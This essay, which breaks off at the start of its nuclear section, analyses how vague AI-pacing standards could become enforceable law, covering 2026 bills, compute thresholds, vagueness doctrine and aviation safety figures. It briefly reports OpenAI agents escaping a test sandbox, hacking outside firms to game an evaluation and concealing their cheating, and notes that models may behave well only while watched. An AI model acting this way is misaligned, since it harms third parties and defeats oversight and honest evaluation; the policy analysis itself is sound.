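# Turning vague safety standards for AI development into enforceable legal criteria

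## The standards in question and what it takes to enforce one

Lawmakers, AI companies and campaign groups ask developers of artificial intelligence to work at a safe pace, take reasonable precautions and keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. These phrases state aims, but a court or agency deciding whether a company has broken the law has to know what to measure, where the limit lies and what counts as proof. Lawmakers can settle those points in a statute or leave them to a regulator or judges, but somebody has to settle them before anyone can enforce the standards.

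On September 14, 2026, Reuters reported that US Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make AI companies demonstrate "reasonable" precautions against harm from their products. The commerce secretary could demand evidence and send government auditors to test the products. The same draft would let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable. The negotiators therefore had a good idea of who would enforce the standard and what could happen to a company that failed it, but not of what a company must do to meet it. Without a clear threshold, a company that tested a new system for two weeks and one that tested for six months could both claim to comply.

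### Rules, standards and the seven parts of a criterion

In law, rules and standards differ largely in when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as a number, a deadline or a list. A standard uses general words such as "reasonable care", and whoever applies it decides what those words require in each case, often after the harm has occurred. People who must comply with a standard therefore have to guess how it will be applied.

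Traffic law uses both rules, such as a 50 km/h speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. The authorities need seven things to enforce either one.

| Part of the criterion | "Maximum 50 km/h" | "Drive at a safe speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every driver on that stretch of road | Every driver |
| What triggers the duty | Passing the sign | Driving at all |
| What officials measure | Speed | Open: speed, weather, traffic, visibility, brakes |
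| The limit | 50 km/h | Open |
| The evidence | A reading from a calibrated device | Skid marks, witnesses, expert opinion |
| The decision-maker | A police officer, then a court if the driver objects | A court, usually after a crash |
| The sanction | A fine on a fixed scale | A fine or damages that the court sets |

The two versions differ mostly in the middle rows. Once the legislature has chosen a measure and a limit, the evidence is simple and the decision-maker has little left to decide, but if it leaves those two open, everything below them in the table gets harder.

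For part of the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, only a duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour, because the wording did not give drivers fair notice of what speed broke the law.

A speed limit is measurable, but it is only a proxy for crashes, which are what legislators care about. A 50 km/h limit permits 50 on black ice and punishes 55 on a dry, empty road at dawn. The duty to drive safely gets both cases right if the court judges well, and courts have a long record of road accidents to draw on. No such record exists for advanced AI, and waiting for one to build up is a poor plan if the harm is a catastrophe. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says of its own proposals that the assessment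 of risk has to look forward, because judging after the event fails when a single failure is irreversible.

### The AI terms that a criterion has to use

Filling in the seven parts for AI requires some technical terms. Developers train a model by using software to repeatedly adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the model performs well on text, code and other tasks. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Many of today's products are agents, in which the model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

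Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, on specialized chips in data centers. People measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, and draft law already uses this count to set which developers it would cover. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, but each law draws that line differently, some in operations and others in dollars.

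The split between training and inference matters for slowing AI development without shutting the industry down, because a company forbidden to train can still sell access to the models it has. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project describes, the government orders companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for building anything new.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement, with AI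 doing essentially all of the work, might become possible by the summer of 2027. He writes that progress after that point might be 2 to 20 times as fast as now. This is a wide forecast, but it bears on the choice of what triggers a legal duty. Self-improvement happens inside a company, with models that customers may never have seen, so a duty that begins when a product goes on sale begins too late to affect it.

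Finally, pacing means deliberately limiting how soon developers build AI systems above a given capability. Like a speed limit, it is a proxy. The AI Futures Project wants to reduce risk, and it calls the pace of progress an imperfect stand-in for risk.

### How pace became a legal question in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defenses against new capabilities.

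Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill is a useful example because it defines several of the seven parts precisely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's account gives no comparable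 figure for how grave an incident must be before the department may act.

The bill's precise terms also leave a gap. They let a court decide quickly, but they don't guarantee that the bill covers the right events. A covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and a covered system must be one that the company offers to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill, read literally, would not cover the event that prompted it.

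Pacing takes its name from "Pacing the Frontier", a July 28 letter signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The count passed 1,200 within a day. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow down in case it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They asked for ways to measure and enforce a limit, but left the limit itself to be set later.

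OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that acceleration "may be so high" at some future point that the world will need to pace it, according to a statement reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A regulator could not act on that sentence because it does not specify how high is too high. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, takes up the measuring half of the letter's request. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to track how far AI systems develop later AI systems on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, which by then counted more than 1,300 signers of the letter.

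Amodei's September essay went further than the letter and argued that the industry must slow down now. He gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement. He proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, then coordination within democracies, then coordination between governments. He described the goal as building AI at a "balanced rate", with "adequate time" to make models safe. Both phrases are standards, but a company trying to move quickly would interpret them differently from a cautious regulator.

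Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the weekend of September 12, saying America must stay ahead of China. The following Monday, Trump added that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

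What the White House offered in place of a law was a page of commitments. On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered the government to use for AI from that day. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

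- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore pass quite different tests and both report success. The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A White House body called the SI Force has since set at least one deadline for them, giving frontier developers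 until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The midterm elections in November changed who will write any statute. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation and includes speed limits among its five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A fixed period would turn "adequate time", the wording of less than three months earlier, into a requirement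 that an inspector could check.

### Where Congress stands in December

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas would be in the final legislation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

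Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July text combines a precise definition with an open standard. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A court would know what counts as a catastrophe but would still have to decide how much protection against one is enough.

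The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is the first to deal with pace directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues quote the draft as letting CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. This wording identifies who would decide and two things they could measure, but it gives no figure, so the limit would have to be set later. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) ties those powers to "a serious and immediate danger", which is also a vague standard.

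Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Even a ban needs a measure and a limit, as the other rules do, because somebody must determine which systems count as superintelligence, preferably before a company finishes building them.

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". But the new Democratic majorities in Congress are too small to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin therefore expects California to move first. Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations include emergency shutdown orders and a legal power to cap the compute a company uses to have AI do AI research. The state legislature returns on December 7.

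## Why the pace of AI development is hard to define in law

Most of the phrases now used to describe the pace of AI development come from people who were not drafting law. A legislator could copy Amodei's "balanced rate" and "adequate time" into a bill, along with the proposal that outside evaluators confirm that companies took that time. The bill would establish who has the duty and who checks compliance, but it would give a judge no way to tell a balanced rate from an unbalanced one.

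### The phrases and what they leave blank

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on November 9, 2026, to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to publish the known risks of their systems, give qualified independent experts access to them, and build in ways to interrupt them. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Non-sensitive results will go into a public repository in a standard format.

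The Paris Call's promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A developer can therefore skip any test it considers inappropriate without breaking the promise. The French presidency's communiqué also sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

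Campaigners against superintelligence have used wording that is no easier to apply. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft treaty to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. The word doesn't specify when creating superintelligence would stop being premature, so the treaty's articles limit chips and training instead. A U.S. Senate draft from March 2026, which would stop the construction of AI data centers, quotes two further appeals. One is the 2023 open letter that asked all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. The other is a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in".

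| Phrase | What it settles | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| "Balanced rate", "adequate time" | Who is covered; part of the evidence, through outside evaluators | Trigger, measure, limit, decision-maker, sanction |
| Outside testing "where appropriate" | Who is covered; the subjects of the tests; who produces the evidence | Trigger, limit, decision-maker, sanction |
| "Premature" creation of superintelligence | Nothing on its own | All seven parts |
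| A pause of "at least 6 months" above GPT-4 | Who is covered; how long the pause lasts; a limit, in the form of a named model | How to measure "powerful"; evidence; sanction |
| "Broad scientific consensus", "strong public buy-in" | The kind of evidence: expert and public opinion | How many scientists or voters are enough; who counts them; sanction |

Only the 2023 letter contains anything close to a measurable threshold, and it was soon out of date. Within about two years, developers were releasing free models that outscored the original GPT-4 on many tests and ran on a single graphics card. A law that froze everything "more powerful than GPT-4" would by then have applied to hobbyists.

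### A rate of what?

Unlike the speed of a car, the pace of AI development has no agreed unit. Suppose that over one year an AI company quadruples the compute it uses for training, cuts its releases from four to two, and raises its score on a well-known test from 92% to 96%. Its engineers also write eight times as much code. The company has slowed down as measured by releases but sped up by the other measures. Even the change in the test score is ambiguous, because a gain of four percentage points sounds modest but means the model makes half as many errors, down from 8% to 4%.

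Tests of this kind, called benchmarks, come closest to measuring what a model can do. They can't measure further progress once models approach full marks, so a law that capped yearly gains on a benchmark would stop restraining anyone at about the point where the models became most capable. Developers also adapt to them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes how companies organize development pipelines around standardized tests and safety audits, and argues that this pressure makes the measures less accurate. The article also argues that the usual remedy, writing a harder test whenever an old one stops being useful, treats each failure as a local technical problem when the whole system produces them. This remedy suits a legislature even less, because each new test could require a new scale and a new limit.

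Releases are easy to count, but companies decide what to call a release. A developer can bundle a year of progress into one product or spread it over twelve updates. It can also release nothing and use its best model internally.

The speed of research inside a company is the measure of pace closest to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is evidence of acceleration, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed, since an engineer with an AI assistant may write more code for the same result. The figure also came from internal data that the company had not previously reported. A regulator who based a speed limit on this measure would have to rely on each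 company to count its own code by its own method.

Existing drafts often define the regulated act in a way that excludes a developer's internal work. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill on advanced AI whose text is on Congress.wiki, defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a company that uses a new model internally to design the next one has not deployed the new model.

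### Comparing safety with capability

Amodei wants to pace AI development so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" with capabilities. Many people would accept that as the aim of a law, but a legal test would have to measure the growth of capability and the growth of safety on a common scale. There are several imperfect units for capability and no agreed unit for safety. Counting safety papers or safety staff would measure effort, while counting incidents would reward a company for not looking for them. Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test ends.

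Even with good measures of capability and safety, "twice as capable and twice as safe" would mean little. A legislature could avoid comparing how fast the two improve by deciding what protection each level of capability requires and forbidding developers to pass that level until they have it. Somebody would have to write these conditions, but an auditor could at least check whether a developer meets them.

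A law could also try to slow capability research while leaving safety research free, but the two overlap. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgments of their behavior, partly to give systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied it to language models, including ChatGPT. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the company reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method made models both better behaved and far more useful, so an inspector could correctly have classified the project as either safety or capability work.

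"Adequate time" for safety research also depends on what researchers can learn from the models they have, so a fixed number of days cannot define it. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or act coherently. He compares studying their alignment, meaning how far they behave as intended, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he considers current models rich material for safety research. If he is right, a freeze imposed too early would have given safety researchers time they could not use well.

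### How a proxy drifts: the case of training compute

Since nobody can measure danger directly, legislators choose a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how careless drafting or new technology can break the link between a legal rule's proxy and its real purpose, making the rule ineffective or even counterproductive. The article borrows the term "misspecification" from AI safety research, where "specification" refers to how people tell a system what they want from it. It lists "frontier AI" and compute thresholds among the proxy terms in existing AI regulation.

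In 1934, for example, the US Congress defined a machine gun by its mechanism, as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Manufacturers later sold bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger. The rifle then fires nearly as fast as a machine gun, but the trigger moves for every shot. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that such a rifle is not a machine gun, so the 1934 definition does not cover it, even though it poses the danger that led Congress to write the law.

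Training compute is the most common proxy in AI law. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. But its link to danger weakens for at least three reasons.

One is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers with the group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it needs

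C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

A legislature might set its threshold at 10^25 operations because a worrying capability needs that much training. If the number of operations needed halves every eight months, the same capability would need about 4.4 × 10^23 after three years, some 23 times fewer. The reduction would be about 6-fold if the halving time were 14 months, and nearly 150-fold if it were 5 months. The legislature would therefore have to lower its threshold each year without knowing by how much.

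Research from 2025 makes the correction harder still. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and a survey of other research explained less than a hundredfold gain. They could account for most of the rest only by assuming that some gains grow with the size of the training run, especially the gain from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer with a large budget may therefore have gained much more from the same ideas than one with a small budget, in which case no single conversion factor would be right for both.

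Meanwhile, the leading developers' training compute grew about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years, so a threshold that once caught only the leaders eventually catches companies well behind them. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a capability that now needs less compute, and too low to single out the frontier. The second problem arose with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its drafters had assumed that its strictest duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the EU threshold of 10^25 operations suited a time when a handful of models crossed it and might soon fail.

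The remaining reason is that much of a model's ability now comes from what happens after the main training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows the size of the effect. DeepSeek built it on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and had trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per piece, so the total was

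6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a third of the EU line. DeepSeek then let a version of the model practice on problems with checkable answers. This took about 100,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for the base model, and raised its score on a difficult high school mathematics contest from about 16% to more than 70%. When the researchers had the finished model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the score reached about 87%. That last step added no training compute at all.

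The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that legal thresholds for training compute stop working as intended if developers improve performance by using more compute each time a customer uses a model. If they use the extra compute inside the company, for example to produce data for the next model to learn from, the effect is less clear and depends partly on whether the law counts such work as training.

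Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* that California, New York and the EU were wrong to treat compute as a proxy for risk, because small models in sensitive settings can also do harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) is more moderate, recommending that regulators use technical proxies sparingly and weigh them against the alternatives. Neither argument rules out compute as a first filter. If a threshold only decides which models an agency should examine, an error does limited damage, since it wastes an examination or misses a model that another trigger may catch. An error does much more damage if the threshold decides who goes to prison or which models the law considers safe.

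### Vagueness and fair notice

In the United States, the Constitution limits how far a legislature can avoid these problems by using general language. The government may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and courts hold that a law violates due process if people cannot tell what it forbids. Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed law was struck down for this reason.

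The Supreme Court gave the standard account of vagueness in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned was convicted under a city ordinance against noise that disturbs a school in session, after he joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. The Court identified two main dangers in vague laws. People can be punished without fair warning, and police, judges and juries can decide each case by their own preferences. But the Court upheld the noise ordinance, noting that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". A person outside a school can tell whether noise is disrupting lessons, because everyone knows roughly what a normal school day is like. "Balanced rate" has no such reference point, because nobody has seen a normal year of AI development to compare others with.

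Ten years later, in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, the Court explained why some laws need more precision than others. An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop called Flipside challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it, but lost. The Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can be expected to read the law before acting and can often ask an agency what it means. It also tolerates more where the penalty is civil, since mistakes have less severe consequences. A requirement that the offender knew what they were doing can make up for some unclear wording. The Court is stricter with laws that threaten free speech, and AI companies might well argue that restrictions on publishing a model threaten it.

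In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a federal clause that lengthened the sentences of repeat offenders whose earlier crimes carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its risk and then decide how much risk was enough, so both the estimate and the threshold were uncertain. The Court added that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. This suggests that a statute against releasing an AI model without reasonable tests would be fairly hard to challenge as vague, since a court can look at the tests. A crime that depended on what a model might do in an imagined future would be easier to challenge.

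### Twenty years in prison for superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, attaches the highest penalty to one of the least settled terms. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies that violate it could lose their federal charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* specifies that this applies to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by unaffiliated individuals. The bill is still in committee and will lapse with the current Congress in January.

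According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the proposed ban defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had already narrowed the first half of the definition. Their earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains. The September release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The earlier wording could have covered chatbots already in use, which match human performance in a broad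 range of subjects. But applying the "most domains" test requires a list of domains, and the definition also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with.

Suppose a law makes it a serious crime to approve a superintelligent model, defined as one that outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. An evaluator tests a new model on 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 80 of them but the best specialists on only 30. The executive who approved it has committed a crime if the law compares the model with average adults, but has approved an ordinary product if the law compares it with specialists. A different evaluator, who chose more tasks from law and fewer from plumbing, could reverse either result.

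The second half is hard to prove. No one can safely test a system's ability to disempower humanity by letting it try, so prosecutors would have to argue from lesser abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, and experts would disagree about whether these together amount to that ability. This resembles the double uncertainty in *Johnson*, which involved estimating the potential harm and then judging whether the estimate was high enough.

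The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could cover systems that already exist. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, and Casar said the bill would ban systems that display them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If a court gave "deceive" its ordinary meaning, those agents would qualify. Casar has also said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", which is consistent with the ban only if "deceive" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation.

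Requiring recklessness would help prosecutors but solve only part of the problem. In US criminal law, a reckless person consciously disregards a serious risk, so an engineer who had no idea that a model might qualify would not be guilty. But a chief executive may know every test result and still not know whether they add up to "most domains". Developers also learn during and after training what a model can do, and by then they may already have developed one that the law forbids.

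A court would probably not strike down the whole bill. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and that rule gives clear notice even if it is a weak proxy. It is less clear when the pause would end. Stan reports that it would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The department could repair some of the vagueness. Companies would have to submit their plans before development, as Roll Call describes, and under *Hoffman Estates* a chance to ask in advance what a law requires counts in the law's favor. To help the prison terms survive, sponsors could have the department publish the list of tasks, the human comparison group and the passing score, and could limit punishment to people who went ahead after a model reached that score or who skipped the test.

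### When open wording costs less

Legislators should not always write numerical rules, for reasons the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (1992). A rule costs more to write than a standard because the legislature has to find out the right answer in advance. With a standard, everyone who needs to know what it means has to work that out, and then a court does so again, which makes it more expensive to use. Which one costs less overall depends largely on how often people will need the answer.

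Suppose a rule costs D more to draft than a standard but saves k each time a company, lawyer or judge applies the law. If the law is applied n times before the rule needs rewriting, the rule is cheaper when n × k > D. Millions of drivers pass speed limit signs every day, so n is huge and a numerical limit is worth the extra drafting cost. In Kaplow's analysis, standards are better for conduct that is rare and varies from case to case.

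Frontier AI has few developers, so the extra cost of writing a rule is spread over few decisions. To use invented but not absurd figures, if a good rule costs $20 million more than a standard in research and consultation and saves $500,000 per decision, it pays for itself after 40 decisions. Ten companies that each face four such decisions a year would reach that point in one year, which favors the rule. But if the rule goes out of date after six months, it will have served only 20 decisions, and the public will have recovered only half of the extra cost. Drift in a proxy therefore weakens the economic case for rules as well as their accuracy.

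A standard saves effort partly because nobody has to settle what its words mean until a case arises, but that is too late if the case is an irreversible disaster. An agency can keep the open wording and still avoid this problem by applying the standard before a company trains or releases a model, as a building inspector approves plans before construction. The company then learns what "adequate" means for its own model while it can still change course. The agency needs enough expertise to give a good answer and enough staff to give it quickly.

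The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses the problem of outdated wording with an interpretation clause in its safety chapter. Under the clause, commitments should be interpreted in light of their aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The clause cites the rapid pace of AI development as a reason for this approach. A developer whose method met the wording of a commitment but defeated its purpose could not rely on the wording alone.

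The EU can write this way partly because companies sign the code voluntarily and no one goes to prison for breaking it. US courts apply nearly the opposite presumption, the rule of lenity, to criminal statutes. If serious doubt about a statute's meaning remains after a court has tried every other method of interpretation, it adopts the reading that favors the defendant. An American law could use a purpose clause to guide an agency that grants licenses or orders more testing, but prosecutors would need a limit that the defendant could have identified beforehand.

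## How aviation, nuclear and workplace law gave safety words numbers

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and factories have long enforced vague terms such as "adequate" by working out numbers for them. The best-known probability in each field is not binding law, but it influences legally binding decisions.

### Aviation: "extremely improbable"

US regulations for large airplanes require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The regulations define an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the total operating life of all airplanes of that type. Engineers use a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour, which comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). This advisory circular does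 not have the force of law, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply.

The words and the figure are roughly consistent. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the chance that a given catastrophic failure ever occurs in that fleet is about 7%. The FAA also pairs words with figures for less serious failures.

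| Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Meaning in words | Figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | May happen several times across a number of airplanes of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of the whole type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
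| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole type | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from their work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which began in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Systems on the new airplane should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an airplane proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

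10^−6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour.

The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

No manufacturer can test an airplane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers consider what would happen if each of the airplane's functions failed, then trace every catastrophic outcome back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose an airplane has two control channels and crashes only if both fail on the same flight. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and the average flight lasts 2.5 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on one flight is (2.5 × 10^−5)² = 6.25 × 10^−10, or 2.5 × 10^−10 per hour, which is within the limit. But if one channel failure in 100 comes from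 something that also disables the other channel, such as a fire, the airplane loses both at least once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The FAA therefore wants separate studies of fires, bird strikes, design mistakes and other shared causes.

The FAA also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on calculated probabilities. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA does not ask for numerical estimates of crew error because it considers them infeasible. Evacuations also vary too much to give reliable probabilities, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for some evacuation equipment instead.

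Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how much a safety analysis depends on its assumptions. Boeing had classified unwanted activation of a flight-control function as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. That classification allowed the function to depend on a single sensor. Congress later told the FAA to emphasize documenting failure modes and pilots' response times to them, and the FAA did so in the 2024 circular.

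### Nuclear power: "adequate protection"

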